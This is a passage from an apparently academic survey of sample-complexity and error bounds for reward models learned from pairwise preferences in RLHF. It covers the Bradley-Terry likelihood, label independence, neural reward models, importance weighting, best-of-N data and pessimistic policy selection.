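The argument still works if the optimizer stops at an average loss within $\eta$ of the minimum, but the bound on $u$ grows by at most $\sqrt{2\eta/\gamma}$. With $RB=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, this term is 0.14, which is not negligible.

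Most upper bounds for maximum likelihood in this field rely on the same argument, including the one for fixed items. Zhu and colleagues reuse it for comparisons of whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions), where $z_i$ is the difference between two sums of features. This makes the curvature constant much worse, because the reward difference between two ten-step trajectories can be ten times as large as the difference between two single steps.

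### What the noise has to satisfy

Only the concentration step uses independence. Without independence, we know only that the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is at most $1/n$ and that no noise term exceeds 1, which gives $G^2\le1$ however many labels there are.

The proof still holds, with $n/m$ in place of $n$, if the labels form independent clusters of at most $m$ labels, with arbitrary dependence inside each. The inequality for quadratic forms requires only that every weighted sum of the noise terms has sufficiently light tails, and clustering enlarges the relevant variance bound by a factor of at most $m$. For the contractor who enters every label ten times, replacing $n$ with $n/10$ is exactly the right correction.

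Some dependence between labels does not weaken the error bound. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), two sources label the same comparison, each with its own reward function. Their two labels may depend on each other in any way, because the method fits the two rewards separately and each proof involves only one source's noise. The paper still assumes independence across comparisons.

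A nonzero mean in the label noise matters more than dependence between the noise terms. If the true label probabilities, given the pairs, differ from the Bradley-Terry values by $b_i$, then $G$ grows by up to the root-mean-square of the $b_i$, and the error bound grows by $2/\gamma$ times as much. With $RB=1$ and a root-mean-square difference of five percentage points, the bound grows by as much as 0.95, and more labels do not reduce this increase.

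The proof does not use the distribution of the prompts or the responses, so neither needs to be independent. All the prompts may come from one long conversation, and the two responses need not answer the same prompt, as Zhu and colleagues remark in a footnote. However, the pairs must not depend on the noise. If earlier labels helped to select later pairs, $M$ would depend on $\varepsilon$, and the inequality would no longer apply.

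The error bound is general, but it covers only the pairs in the dataset. If a reward has two features, length and accuracy, and the compared responses differ only in length, the data-weighted error can be tiny while the coefficient on accuracy is completely wrong. The lemma with $\lambda>0$ does cover that coefficient, but in a direction with no data its bound is no better than the restriction $\|v\|\le2B$, which holds without any labels. Predicting rewards for new prompts, or for the responses of a newly trained policy, requires an assumption about how the new feature differences relate to $\Sigma$.

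### The cost of lopsided comparisons

The constant $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward difference the assumptions allow, where a label is least informative. The bound is proportional to $1/\gamma$, and the number of labels needed for a given error is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, which grows like $e^{4RB}$.

The table gives the number of labels for a typical error of 0.1 in the reward differences of compared pairs, with 100 features. One column uses the explicit bound above at $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=0$. The last column uses the classical approximation from the inverse Fisher information, for a dataset where every pair's reward difference is close to the largest permitted.

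| $RB$ | Win probability at the largest difference | $1/\gamma$ | Labels under the bound | Labels under the classical approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 1.9 million | 95,000 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 57 | 67 million | 570,000 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 405 | 3.4 billion | 4.1 million |

Going from $RB=1$ to $RB=3$ multiplies the guaranteed requirement by about 1,800 but the classical one by only 43, because the guaranteed requirement has a second factor of $1/\gamma$. The proof uses the smallest possible curvature, which occurs when a comparison is lopsided, and the largest possible noise, which occurs when it is even, although no comparison can be both. When the response with the higher reward wins 99.8% of the time, the variance of the label is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the bound of 0.25 used in the proof.

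The remaining factor of 43 comes from the data. No analysis can remove it when the pairs are fixed and all lopsided, because the labels then carry so little information.

### Work that weakens the exponential dependence

One way to avoid counting the worst case twice is to use the actual curvature at each comparison. This works because the logistic curve is *self-concordant*, meaning that its second derivative is never larger in absolute value than its first, $|\sigma''(t)|\le\sigma'(t)$. If the predicted difference for a pair moves by 1, the slope there changes by a factor of at most $e\approx2.7$. So once the estimate is close to the truth, the curvature at each pair is close to its true value, and $\gamma$ matters mainly for getting the estimate that close.

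*Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) takes this route for problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option, observes a noisy outcome and tries to lose as little reward as possible. Older bounds on the total reward lost grow linearly with the inverse of the smallest curvature, and the paper builds on recent proofs that use self-concordance to greatly reduce that dependence. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) uses a version of the same property for the training loss of a reward model that learns from a stream of comparisons. Both papers study online settings, whereas *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* uses a dataset collected beforehand and still bounds the curvature over the whole parameter set, as Zhu and colleagues did.

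The other way is to avoid lopsided comparisons. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a chatbot that keeps generating new responses for annotators to compare while it trains. Earlier guarantees in this setting required a number of comparisons exponential in the range of the rewards, $R_{\max}$, and some researchers had conjectured that nothing better was possible. The exponential enters when a proof converts an error in win probability into an error in reward by dividing by $\sigma'$ of the reward difference.

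Several existing methods pair a response from the current chatbot with one from a fixed, weaker model. As training progresses, the current chatbot wins nearly every time, and the labels stop showing which of its responses are better. Chen and colleagues instead replace the opponent at intervals with the latest trained version. The benefit follows from an inequality about three responses to one prompt: the best possible response, the current one and the opponent's. If the current response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, then

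$$\text{reward shortfall}\;\le\;20\,R_{\max}\times\text{shortfall in win probability},$$

where both shortfalls compare the current response with the best one, and the win probabilities are against the opponent. The factor is linear in $R_{\max}$, not exponential, and the final guarantee requires a number of comparisons polynomial in $R_{\max}$.

This result bounds how much reward the trained chatbot gives up, and a chatbot can produce excellent responses without an accurate estimate of how bad the terrible ones are. The result therefore doesn't improve Lemma 3.1. It also doesn't contradict the information limit for fixed pairs, because the algorithm chooses its own opponents.

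### Rewards that are not linear in the parameters

Developers normally train the features along with the last layer, so the reward is not linear in the parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to this case under three bounds that hold for all allowed parameters: the reward is at most $\alpha_0$ in size, its gradient in $\theta$ at most $\alpha_1$, and its matrix of second derivatives at most $\alpha_2$. With $\Sigma$ now built from the gradients of the reward differences at $\theta^*$, they obtain

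$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\Big(\lambda+\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B\Big)B^2},$$

where $\gamma$ has $2\alpha_0$ in its exponents. For a linear reward $\alpha_2=0$, and the earlier lemma returns. Otherwise the terms with $\alpha_2$ stay the same size however large $n$ becomes. With $\alpha_0=1$, the first of them alone contributes $9.5\,\alpha_2B^2$ under the root, so the bound is useful only if the reward is nearly linear. Zhu and colleagues left open how to obtain a bound that vanishes.

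The proof breaks at the curvature step. Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the reward difference for pair $i$. The second derivative of the loss now contains the extra term

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma(f_i(\theta))-y_i\big)\nabla^2f_i(\theta),$$

which can bend the loss downwards. Zhu and colleagues subtract the worst case, $2\alpha_2$ in every direction. This is too pessimistic near the truth, where each bracket is minus the label noise, so that the sum averages out over independent labels. Far from the truth there is no such cancellation, and the loss may have other low points.

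With unlimited data, the true parameter still minimizes the loss, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities is zero there. But in a neural network many parameter vectors give the same rewards (for example, swapping two hidden units leaves the rewards unchanged), so comparisons cannot determine $\theta^*$ itself. Later theory measures error in the rewards or the win probabilities instead.

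The simplest such result concerns a finite list of candidate reward functions. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) works with $N_{\mathcal R}$ candidates in an online setting with $T$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted reward $\hat r$ satisfies at every round $t$

$$\sum_{i=1}^t\big(\Delta_i(\hat r)-\Delta_i(r^*)\big)^2\le2e\log\frac{N_{\mathcal R}T}{\delta},$$

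where $\Delta_i$ is the reward difference on the $i$-th pair. The average squared error on the pairs already seen therefore vanishes as $t$ grows, with no assumption that the reward is linear in anything. But a network with $P$ parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{16P}$ settings, and the bound on the average squared error falls below 1 only after about 60 labels per parameter. For a reward model with a billion parameters, that is 60 billion comparisons.

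### Neural reward models

In 2024, Sun obtained a convergence result for neural networks in a setting between the linear model and full training. The developer keeps the embedding of each prompt and response fixed, as a point in $[0,1]^d$, and trains a network that maps embeddings to rewards. Earlier theory for neural classifiers did not apply directly, because a single network must score both responses and the win probability must depend on the difference between their scores.

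The theorem bounds a Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and predicted win probabilities. Sun caps the log-ratio inside it, since one confident wrong prediction could otherwise make the divergence infinite. If the true reward has smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and training gets close enough to the minimum loss, the capped divergence is at most of order

$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s+d}}\,\log^2n,$$

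multiplied by the depth of the network and the cap, where $a$ is a regularity constant of the true probabilities. Over most of the embedding space the reward differences converge too, but their error carries a factor of $1/(p(1-p))$, with $p$ between the true and predicted win probabilities. This is the inverse slope of the logistic curve again.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the squared error in the rewards, averaged over the distribution of prompts. They split the gap between the expected log-likelihoods of the true and fitted rewards into two parts. One is the error from having only $n$ rows, and the other is the error from approximating the true reward with a network of limited size. Balancing the two gives a squared error of order

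$$d^{\,s}\,n^{-\frac{s}{d+2s}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The first part requires more independence than Lemma 3.1. It compares the average log-likelihood in the dataset with its expected value over new rows, for all networks of the chosen size at once. The standard argument requires whole rows, including prompts and responses, to be independent draws from one distribution. With this assumption, the bound also applies to comparisons outside the dataset.

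Both rates worsen quickly as $d$ grows. With $s=2$ and $d=100$, halving the first term of Luo and colleagues' bound takes $2^{52}$ times as many labels, or about $4.5\times10^{15}$. Sun's rate with $a=1$ requires $2^{26}$ times as many, about 67 million, before counting the logarithms. These guarantees cover even the hardest reward function of the given smoothness, and a real one may be far simpler. If the reward is linear in the embedding, Lemma 3.1 applies, and four times as many labels are enough to halve the error. So the neural theorems prove convergence under weak assumptions, but they do not explain why reward models work with the datasets developers have. Luo and colleagues also use an architecture remote from practice, since its depth grows like $\sqrt n$, which means hundreds of layers for 100,000 labels.

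Luo and colleagues prove a faster rate for the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated reward. Without further assumptions, this loss is at most of the order of the cube root of the squared error. The faster rate requires a *margin condition*: the share of prompts on which the best response beats an alternative with probability below $\tfrac12+t$ is at most of order $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. The exponent on the squared error then rises from $1/3$ to $1/(3-2\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1/2$, for example, the share of such prompts is at most of order $t$, and the exponent is $1/2$.

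Clear preferences therefore help here, while in Lemma 3.1 they seem to do harm, because the two results concern different tasks. A wide gap makes it easy to identify the better response but hard to measure how much better it is. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) makes the same distinction for logistic regression in general, where a stronger signal makes labels easier to predict but may make the estimated probabilities worse. Luo and colleagues hold the range of rewards fixed, and their constants depend on the smallest curvature over that range, so a wider range still raises the number of labels their theorem requires.

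The choice of pairs involves the same trade-off. Sun shows that, under certain assumptions about the spread of rewards, comparing responses to different prompts increases the typical reward difference, so annotators pick the truly better response more often. In one calculation with normally distributed rewards, a tenfold increase in variance raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. But Sun also concludes from the factor $1/(p(1-p))$ that compared responses should be fairly close in reward. Comparing across prompts suits a developer who needs only the order of the responses, while comparing responses with similar rewards suits one who needs the size of the differences.

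## From the comparisons seen to new prompts, responses and policies

Developers apply a reward model to prompts and responses that no annotator has compared. A small error on the compared pairs does not by itself limit the error on new ones. If the reward can be any function, its values on responses outside the compared pairs can change without affecting the likelihood. A bound for new pairs therefore also requires assuming that the reward has a restricted form, such as a linear one, and that the compared pairs resemble the new ones closely enough to determine the reward on them.

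### The missing step for linear rewards

Suppose first that new pairs come from the same distribution as the old ones, and let $\bar\Sigma=\mathbb E[zz^\top]$ be the covariance of the feature difference $z$ over that distribution. For an estimation error $v$, the average squared error in the reward difference of a new pair is $v^\top\bar\Sigma v$. Lemma 3.1 bounds $v^\top\Sigma v$, the same average over the pairs in the dataset. To extend this bound to new pairs, we have to show that $\Sigma$ is not much smaller than $\bar\Sigma$ in any direction.

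If the pairs are i.i.d., a matrix version of the Chernoff bound does this. Let $h$ be the largest value that $z^\top\bar\Sigma^{-1}z$ can take. The average of this quantity is exactly $d$, so $h\ge d$. Then

$$\Pr\Big(\Sigma\succeq\tfrac12\bar\Sigma\Big)\ \ge\ 1-d\,e^{-n/(8h)}.$$

When the event holds, $v^\top\bar\Sigma v\le2\,v^\top\Sigma v$ for every $v$ at once. The inequality therefore applies to the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate, even though that error depends on the same pairs.

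With $d=100$ and $h=200$, about 12,000 pairs bring the probability of failure below 5%, compared with the 95,000 labels that the classical approximation requires for an error of 0.1 at $RB=1$. Rare features increase the number of pairs needed. If some feature differs in only one pair in 10,000, then $h$ is at least 10,000 and the bound requires about 600,000 pairs. Some increase is unavoidable, because 10,000 random pairs have a 37% chance of containing no pair in which that feature differs.

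This step uses only the independence of the pairs, while Lemma 3.1 uses only the independence of the labels given the pairs. A dataset can satisfy either condition without the other.

### Ten thousand labels on a hundred prompts

Suppose annotators label 100 pairs of responses on each of 100 prompts. The prompts are independent draws from $\rho$, the pairs are independent given their prompt, and the labels are independent given the pairs. (Labels on one prompt may also depend on each other directly, which is a separate problem.) Lemma 3.1 applies with $n=10{,}000$, so the label noise averages out over 10,000 terms, but the variation between prompts averages out over only 100.

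How much this matters depends on how much the prompts differ. If the pairs on every prompt vary in the same features to the same degree, the 10,000 feature differences are as informative as independent draws. At the other extreme, suppose the responses to each prompt differ in only one of 100 features, chosen at random. With 100 prompts, 37 features on average never vary, so the labels carry no information about their coefficients. With 10,000 separate prompts, the chance of missing even one feature is negligible.

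The same limit applies to measuring how well a fixed reward model performs. Suppose its expected logistic loss varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the losses of single pairs on one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the average loss over the dataset is

$$\frac{0.2^2}{100}+\frac{0.5^2}{10{,}000}=0.000425,$$

which gives a standard error of 0.021. With one pair on each of 10,000 prompts, it would be 0.0054. The company's dataset is therefore worth about 680 prompts with one pair each, and no number of extra labels on the same 100 prompts can bring the standard error below 0.02.

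### Bounds for any class of reward functions

For rewards that are not linear, the usual approach is the one Luo and colleagues took for neural networks, comparing average and expected loss for the whole class at once. If the two are close, the fitted reward has nearly the smallest expected loss in the class. How close the two losses are depends on how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the *Rademacher complexity*

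$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{r}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\,\Delta_i(r),$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are fair coin flips with values $\pm1$ and $\mathcal F$ is the set of reward-difference functions. It is large if, for almost any sequence of coin flips, some reward in the class matches them. For linear rewards it is at most $2RB/\sqrt n$.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the result for weighted data. Without weights it reads as follows. If no single loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

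$$\mathcal L(\hat r)-\min_r\mathcal L(r)\ \le\ 4\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+C\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac2\delta},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the expected logistic loss.

The standard proof uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. First, changing one row changes the largest gap between average and expected loss by at most $C/n$, so if the rows are independent, McDiarmid's inequality shows that the gap is close to its mean with high probability. Second, to bound that mean, the proof introduces another dataset from the same distribution and swaps rows between the two according to coin flips. This step needs i.i.d. rows so that the swaps leave the joint distribution unchanged. The last step replaces losses with reward differences and needs no independence, because the logistic loss never changes faster than the reward difference.

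With $RB=1$, 10,000 rows and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the excess loss is 0.14, compared with a loss of 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair. For a correct model, the curvature of the loss only guarantees that the squared error in reward differences is at most $2/\gamma$ times the excess loss. The typical error could therefore still be 1.6, although no reward difference exceeds 2. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 this way requires about 690 million rows. Lemma 3.1 and the concentration step together require 3.8 million for 100 features, because their bound on the squared error falls like $1/n$, while this one falls like $1/\sqrt n$. However, the number of features doesn't appear in the Rademacher bound, so it becomes the better of the two above roughly 19,000 features.

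The company with 100 prompts can still use this bound if it divides its data into 100 batches with one row per prompt. The rows within a batch are i.i.d., and averaging over the batches preserves the bound. But $n$ is now 100, so the bound on the excess loss rises to 1.4, twice the loss of predicting 50% for every comparison.

In 2026 a related bound appeared in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). It also assumes $n$ i.i.d. triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, but it bounds the squared error in reward differences, and it allows the new pairs to come from a different distribution $Q$. If the class is convex and the rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, then up to a constant

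$$\mathbb E_Q\big[(\Delta(\hat r)-\Delta(\bar r))^2\big]\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\sigma'(2B)\,\lambda}\bigg(\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)+\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\bigg),$$

where $\bar r$ is the reward in the class with the smallest expected loss on the training distribution and $\hat{\mathfrak R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity computed on the given pairs. The *connectivity* $\lambda$ is the smallest possible ratio, over any two rewards in the class, of their average squared disagreement on training pairs to that on pairs from $Q$. For unrestricted linear rewards, it is the smallest value of $v^\top\Sigma_Pv/v^\top\Sigma_Qv$, with $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ the covariances of the feature difference under the two distributions. It is zero if some feature matters on the new pairs but never varies in training.

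### Likelihood arguments

A different argument recovers the $1/n$ rate for general classes when the model is correct. Take one wrong candidate reward $r$. On a random row, the expected square root of the ratio between its likelihood and the true one is $1-H^2$, where $H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of the row. If the $n$ rows are i.i.d., the expectations multiply, giving at most $e^{-nH^2}$. By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the probability that the wrong reward fits the data better than the true one. With $\mathcal N$ candidates, any that does so must satisfy $H^2\le\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Converting this into rewards gives an average squared error in the differences of at most

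$$\frac{2\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}.$$

An infinite class of rewards requires a finite substitute for $\mathcal N$. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses the *bracketing number*. A bracket is a lower and an upper function that differ by at most $\epsilon$, and the bracketing number is the number of brackets needed to enclose the label probabilities of every candidate reward. For linear rewards its logarithm is at most of order $d\log(RB/\epsilon)$, so the rate is $d/n$ up to a logarithmic factor. If $\log\mathcal N$ is $d\log n$, the example with 100 features needs about 30 million rows by the formula above. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) also states this kind of bound with bracketing numbers and treats it as a standard result on maximum likelihood.

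The multiplication step doesn't need random pairs, only labels that are independent given the pairs, but the bound then covers the average squared error over the dataset. Zhan and colleagues note that all their proofs also work in this form. Their assumption that the pairs are i.i.d. extends the bound to new pairs.

### When the new pairs come from elsewhere

If no pair is more than $W$ times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the average squared error on new pairs is at most $W$ times the average on old pairs. For example, $W$ is 5 if programming prompts rise from 10% of the data to 50% of the traffic. If the model is correct, the fit needs no adjustment, because the same reward minimizes the loss on both distributions.

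When the model is misspecified, the choice of pairs also affects which reward fits best, as in the earlier cyclic example. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, while the model is linear in length. If the model is fitted to short responses, it learns to prefer longer ones. Reinforcement learning then produces long responses, on which the model is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward lies outside the model class and conclude that the usual estimate is inconsistent from the second policy update on, even with unlimited labels. They describe this shift in responses as the cause of overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

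Their remedy is importance weighting. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy that generated the responses and $\pi$ the current one. Each row's loss gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,\pi(b\mid x)}{\pi_1(a\mid x)\,\pi_1(b\mid x)},$$

which makes the expected loss equal to that on pairs from $\pi$. The label probabilities cancel, so no new labels are necessary. The formula relies on $a$ and $b$ being independent samples from $\pi_1$. If no weight exceeds $W$, the bound of Ackermann and colleagues on the excess loss holds under the new policy with both terms multiplied by $W$.

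For long responses, $W$ can be very large. If $\pi$ makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the ratio is about 17,000 for one response and 300 million for a pair of such responses. The typical loss of effective sample size is smaller than in this worst case but still large. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with variance $s^2$, the effective sample size is about $n\,e^{-s^2}$. At $s=2$, which corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler divergence of one nat per response between $\pi$ and $\pi_1$, 10,000 rows give an effective sample size of about 180, and at $s=3$ they give about one.

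Raising the weights to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 reduces this loss of effective sample size. With $\eta=1/2$ and $s=2$, the effective sample size recovers to about 3,700, but the fit targets a mixture of old and new conditions, so it is biased for $\pi$. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model with weights after every few policy updates, and they report better final policies than standard methods on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

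The theorem treats $\pi$ as fixed in advance, but here the developer has trained $\pi$ on a reward model fitted to the same labels. The weights therefore depend on the label noise, and the bound has no term for that dependence. Fitting the first reward model on one half of the prompts and the weighted one on the other half would restore the independence, but each model would then have only half the data.

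### Pairs made by best-of-N sampling

Many developers draw several ($K$) candidate responses from a base distribution rather than comparing two random ones. They take the best as the chosen response and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee and colleagues study what the logistic loss recovers from such data when the judge always identifies the best candidate.

They first take a simplified case, in which the rejected response is a separate draw from the base distribution. This satisfies the positive–negative conditional independence described earlier, so a Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$ fits exactly. Let $F$ be the share of base responses that are no better than response $a$. If each single response is improbable, their formula reduces to

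$$r(x,a)\approx(K-1)\log F(x,a)+\text{constant}.$$

This reward ranks responses correctly, but its size depends only on their percentiles, not on how much better one is than another. With $K=4$, a response at the 10th percentile scores 6.9 higher than one at the 1st, while a response at the 99th scores only 0.29 higher than one at the 90th. A policy trained on this reward therefore gains little reward from improving responses that are already good. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of $K$ candidates, the reward becomes $(K-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, which separates responses at the top as strongly as those at the bottom.

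In practice the chosen and rejected responses come from the same set, and the chosen one is always truly better. The loss then keeps falling as the reward differences grow, so it has no finite minimizer, just as with an item that never loses. For a convex class of bounded rewards, Pukdee and colleagues show that the minimizer approaches that of the simplified case as $K$ grows. The mean squared gap between the two minimizers' reward differences is at most of order $1/(K-1)$ when the rejected response is picked at random, and shrinks exponentially in $K$ when it is the worst in the set.

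The choice of $K$ also changes coverage. With $K=2$, 75% of pairs contain a response from the middle half of the quality range. Only 2% do when each pair is the best and worst of 16, so almost all labels compare the top quarter with the bottom quarter. Pairing the best with a random candidate reduces coverage less, since about half the rejected responses come from the middle half. The comparison graph then approaches a star centered on the best response, and a star is connected.

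Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a larger $K$ widens the gaps between responses, making their order easier to learn, but reduces connectivity, making each gap harder to estimate. The evidence that a larger $K$ helps comes from experiments, because their accuracy bound does not establish it. The bound has an error term proportional to $1/(K^2\lambda)$, which seems to reflect the balance between the two effects, but it also contains the factor $1/\sigma'(2B)$. It assumes that the class contains the target reward and lies within $\pm B$, so $B$ must grow in proportion to $K$, as the target's range does. To cover responses from the 1st to the 99th percentile, the factor has to grow about 9,600-fold between $K=2$ and $K=4$, while $K^2$ grows only fourfold.

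In the synthetic data, larger $K$ gave higher accuracy when $n$ was small. With 8,192 or more pairs, $K=2$ was at least as accurate as larger $K$, and at 131,072 pairs it beat $K=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. With responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and another reward model as the judge, 2,048 pairs at $K=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $K=2$, and smaller $K$ never overtook larger $K$.

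Pukdee and colleagues recommend large $K$ when labels are scarce, arguing that a tournament finds the best of $K$ in about $\log_2K$ comparisons. But $\log_2K$ is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes $K-1$ comparisons. If annotators judge two responses at a time, 2,048 pairs at $K=16$ take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs. The recommendation holds only where picking the best of many takes little more effort than comparing two, as it may with images.

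Changing the base distribution also changes what the data cover. The learned gap between two responses widens when more of the base responses fall between them in quality. On a safety dataset, oversampling low-scoring responses raised test accuracy, and oversampling high-scoring ones lowered it considerably.

### From a reward to a policy

A *greedy* policy answers each prompt with the response that has the highest estimated reward. That estimate may be high because of error, so a small average error is not enough to make the policy safe. Zhu and colleagues show this with one prompt and four responses. The true parameter is $\theta^*=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$, and the bound is $B=2$. Annotators compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ $n-1$ times and $a_2$ with $a_3$ once.

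| Response | Features | True reward | Rows containing it | Estimate for large $n$ if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ | 1.46 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n$ | 1.36 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With probability 0.27, $a_2$ wins its only comparison with $a_3$. No other comparison in the data gives information about the first coefficient, so its maximum-likelihood estimate is as large as the bound $B$ allows. The greedy policy then chooses $a_1$ and loses 1 compared with $a_4$.

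Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. Their proof relies on a nearly even split between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which they establish for $n>500$, but the greedy choice can fail without one. It is wrong whenever the first coefficient comes out positive. If $a_2$ beats $a_3$, this happens unless $a_1$ beats $a_2$ in more than about 80% of their comparisons. The result therefore holds for small $n$ too, and the expected loss is about 0.27 when $n$ is large.

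The example depends on the second kind of comparison never becoming more frequent. If 1% of the rows compared $a_2$ with $a_3$, there would be about 100 such rows at $n=10{,}000$, and the greedy policy would almost never make this mistake. Zhan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the greedy policy, assuming that the second response in each pair can be any response, that the data cover the prompts and choices of the best policy, and that near-ties are not too common.

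### Pessimism and its reference point

When coverage is uneven, one can choose the policy with the best worst case. The *pessimistic* estimate of Zhu and colleagues considers all parameters within the error bound of Lemma 3.1. It values a policy $\pi$ by the lowest average of $\theta^\top(\phi(x,\pi(x))-v)$ that any of them gives, where $v$ is a fixed reference vector, and returns the policy with the highest such value. With $\pi^*$ the best policy, its expected loss is, with high probability, at most of order

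$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]-v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\lambda$ is again the ridge term of Lemma 3.1.

The second factor, the coverage term, is small if the compared pairs vary in the direction from $v$ to the average features of the best policy's responses. It doesn't depend on other policies' responses. The bound holds because the true parameter lies in the confidence set, so a policy's pessimistic value never exceeds its true value. The chosen policy is therefore worse than $\pi^*$ by at most the gap between the true and pessimistic values of $\pi^*$.

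In the example, setting $v=0$ gives a coverage term of about 1 for $a_4$, although no annotator saw that response. $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ by the same feature that separates $a_1$ from $a_2$, and annotators compared $a_1$ with $a_2$ $n-1$ times. The coverage term for $a_1$ is about $\sqrt n$, so the pessimistic method rejects $a_1$. With the explicit constants given earlier for Lemma 3.1, the method chooses $a_3$, at a loss of 0.1, until $n$ reaches about 120 million, after which it chooses $a_4$.

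This success depends on the reference vector, because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Setting $v=0$ happens to make $a_3$ the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which here belongs to $a_2$. One label is not enough to rule out that $a_2$ is better than $a_3$, so the pessimistic method then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 every time, whereas the greedy policy loses that much only about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the coverage term for this $v$ is about $\sqrt n$. Pessimism protects against doing worse than the reference, so the reference should be a response or policy that is already acceptable.

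Zhan and colleagues extend the method to general reward classes. Their confidence set contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the maximum, and a reference distribution $\mu$ takes the place of $v$. Let $e_r=r^*-r$ be the error of a candidate reward. Their coverage coefficient for a target policy $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi=\max_r\ \frac{\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\mu}\big[e_r(a)-e_r(b)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[(e_r(a)-e_r(b))^2\big]}},$$

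or zero if that is larger. The loss relative to $\pi$ is at most of order $\frac{C_\pi}{\gamma}\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)/n}$. If $\mu$ is the target policy itself, the coefficient is zero, so the result is at least as good as $\mu$. They recommend using the distribution of one of the two compared responses. Finding the policy is computationally hard in general, and they propose an approximation for practical use.

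Coverage of single steps is not enough when the comparisons are between whole trajectories. If each of ten steps is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, some trajectories are 1,024 times as likely. Zhan and colleagues construct problems with good single-step coverage in which no method's loss goes to zero as the number of comparisons grows, even though the reward is a sum over steps.

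Neither pessimistic method can be much improved in general. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the coverage term may be as large as $\Lambda$, every method has a loss of at least order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem. They use $d/3$ prompts with three responses each, and choose at random which of two responses is better for each prompt. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons gives information about this choice, so if the reward gap is small enough, any method gets it wrong on a fixed fraction of prompts. The proof assumes that the labels are independent given the pairs, because it adds up the information in them. The upper bound matches this lower bound in $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$, but has an extra factor of $1/\gamma$.

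Both upper bounds also require the prompt distribution $\rho$ to be known, because they average the policy's value over it. A developer with 100 prompts can only average over those prompts, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{100}$ regardless of the number of labels.

### Policies with a KL penalty

Developers usually train a policy that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a starting policy $\pi_0$. The optimal policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi_r(a\mid x)\propto\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$. Zhu and colleagues regard such a penalty as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to responses the data cover.

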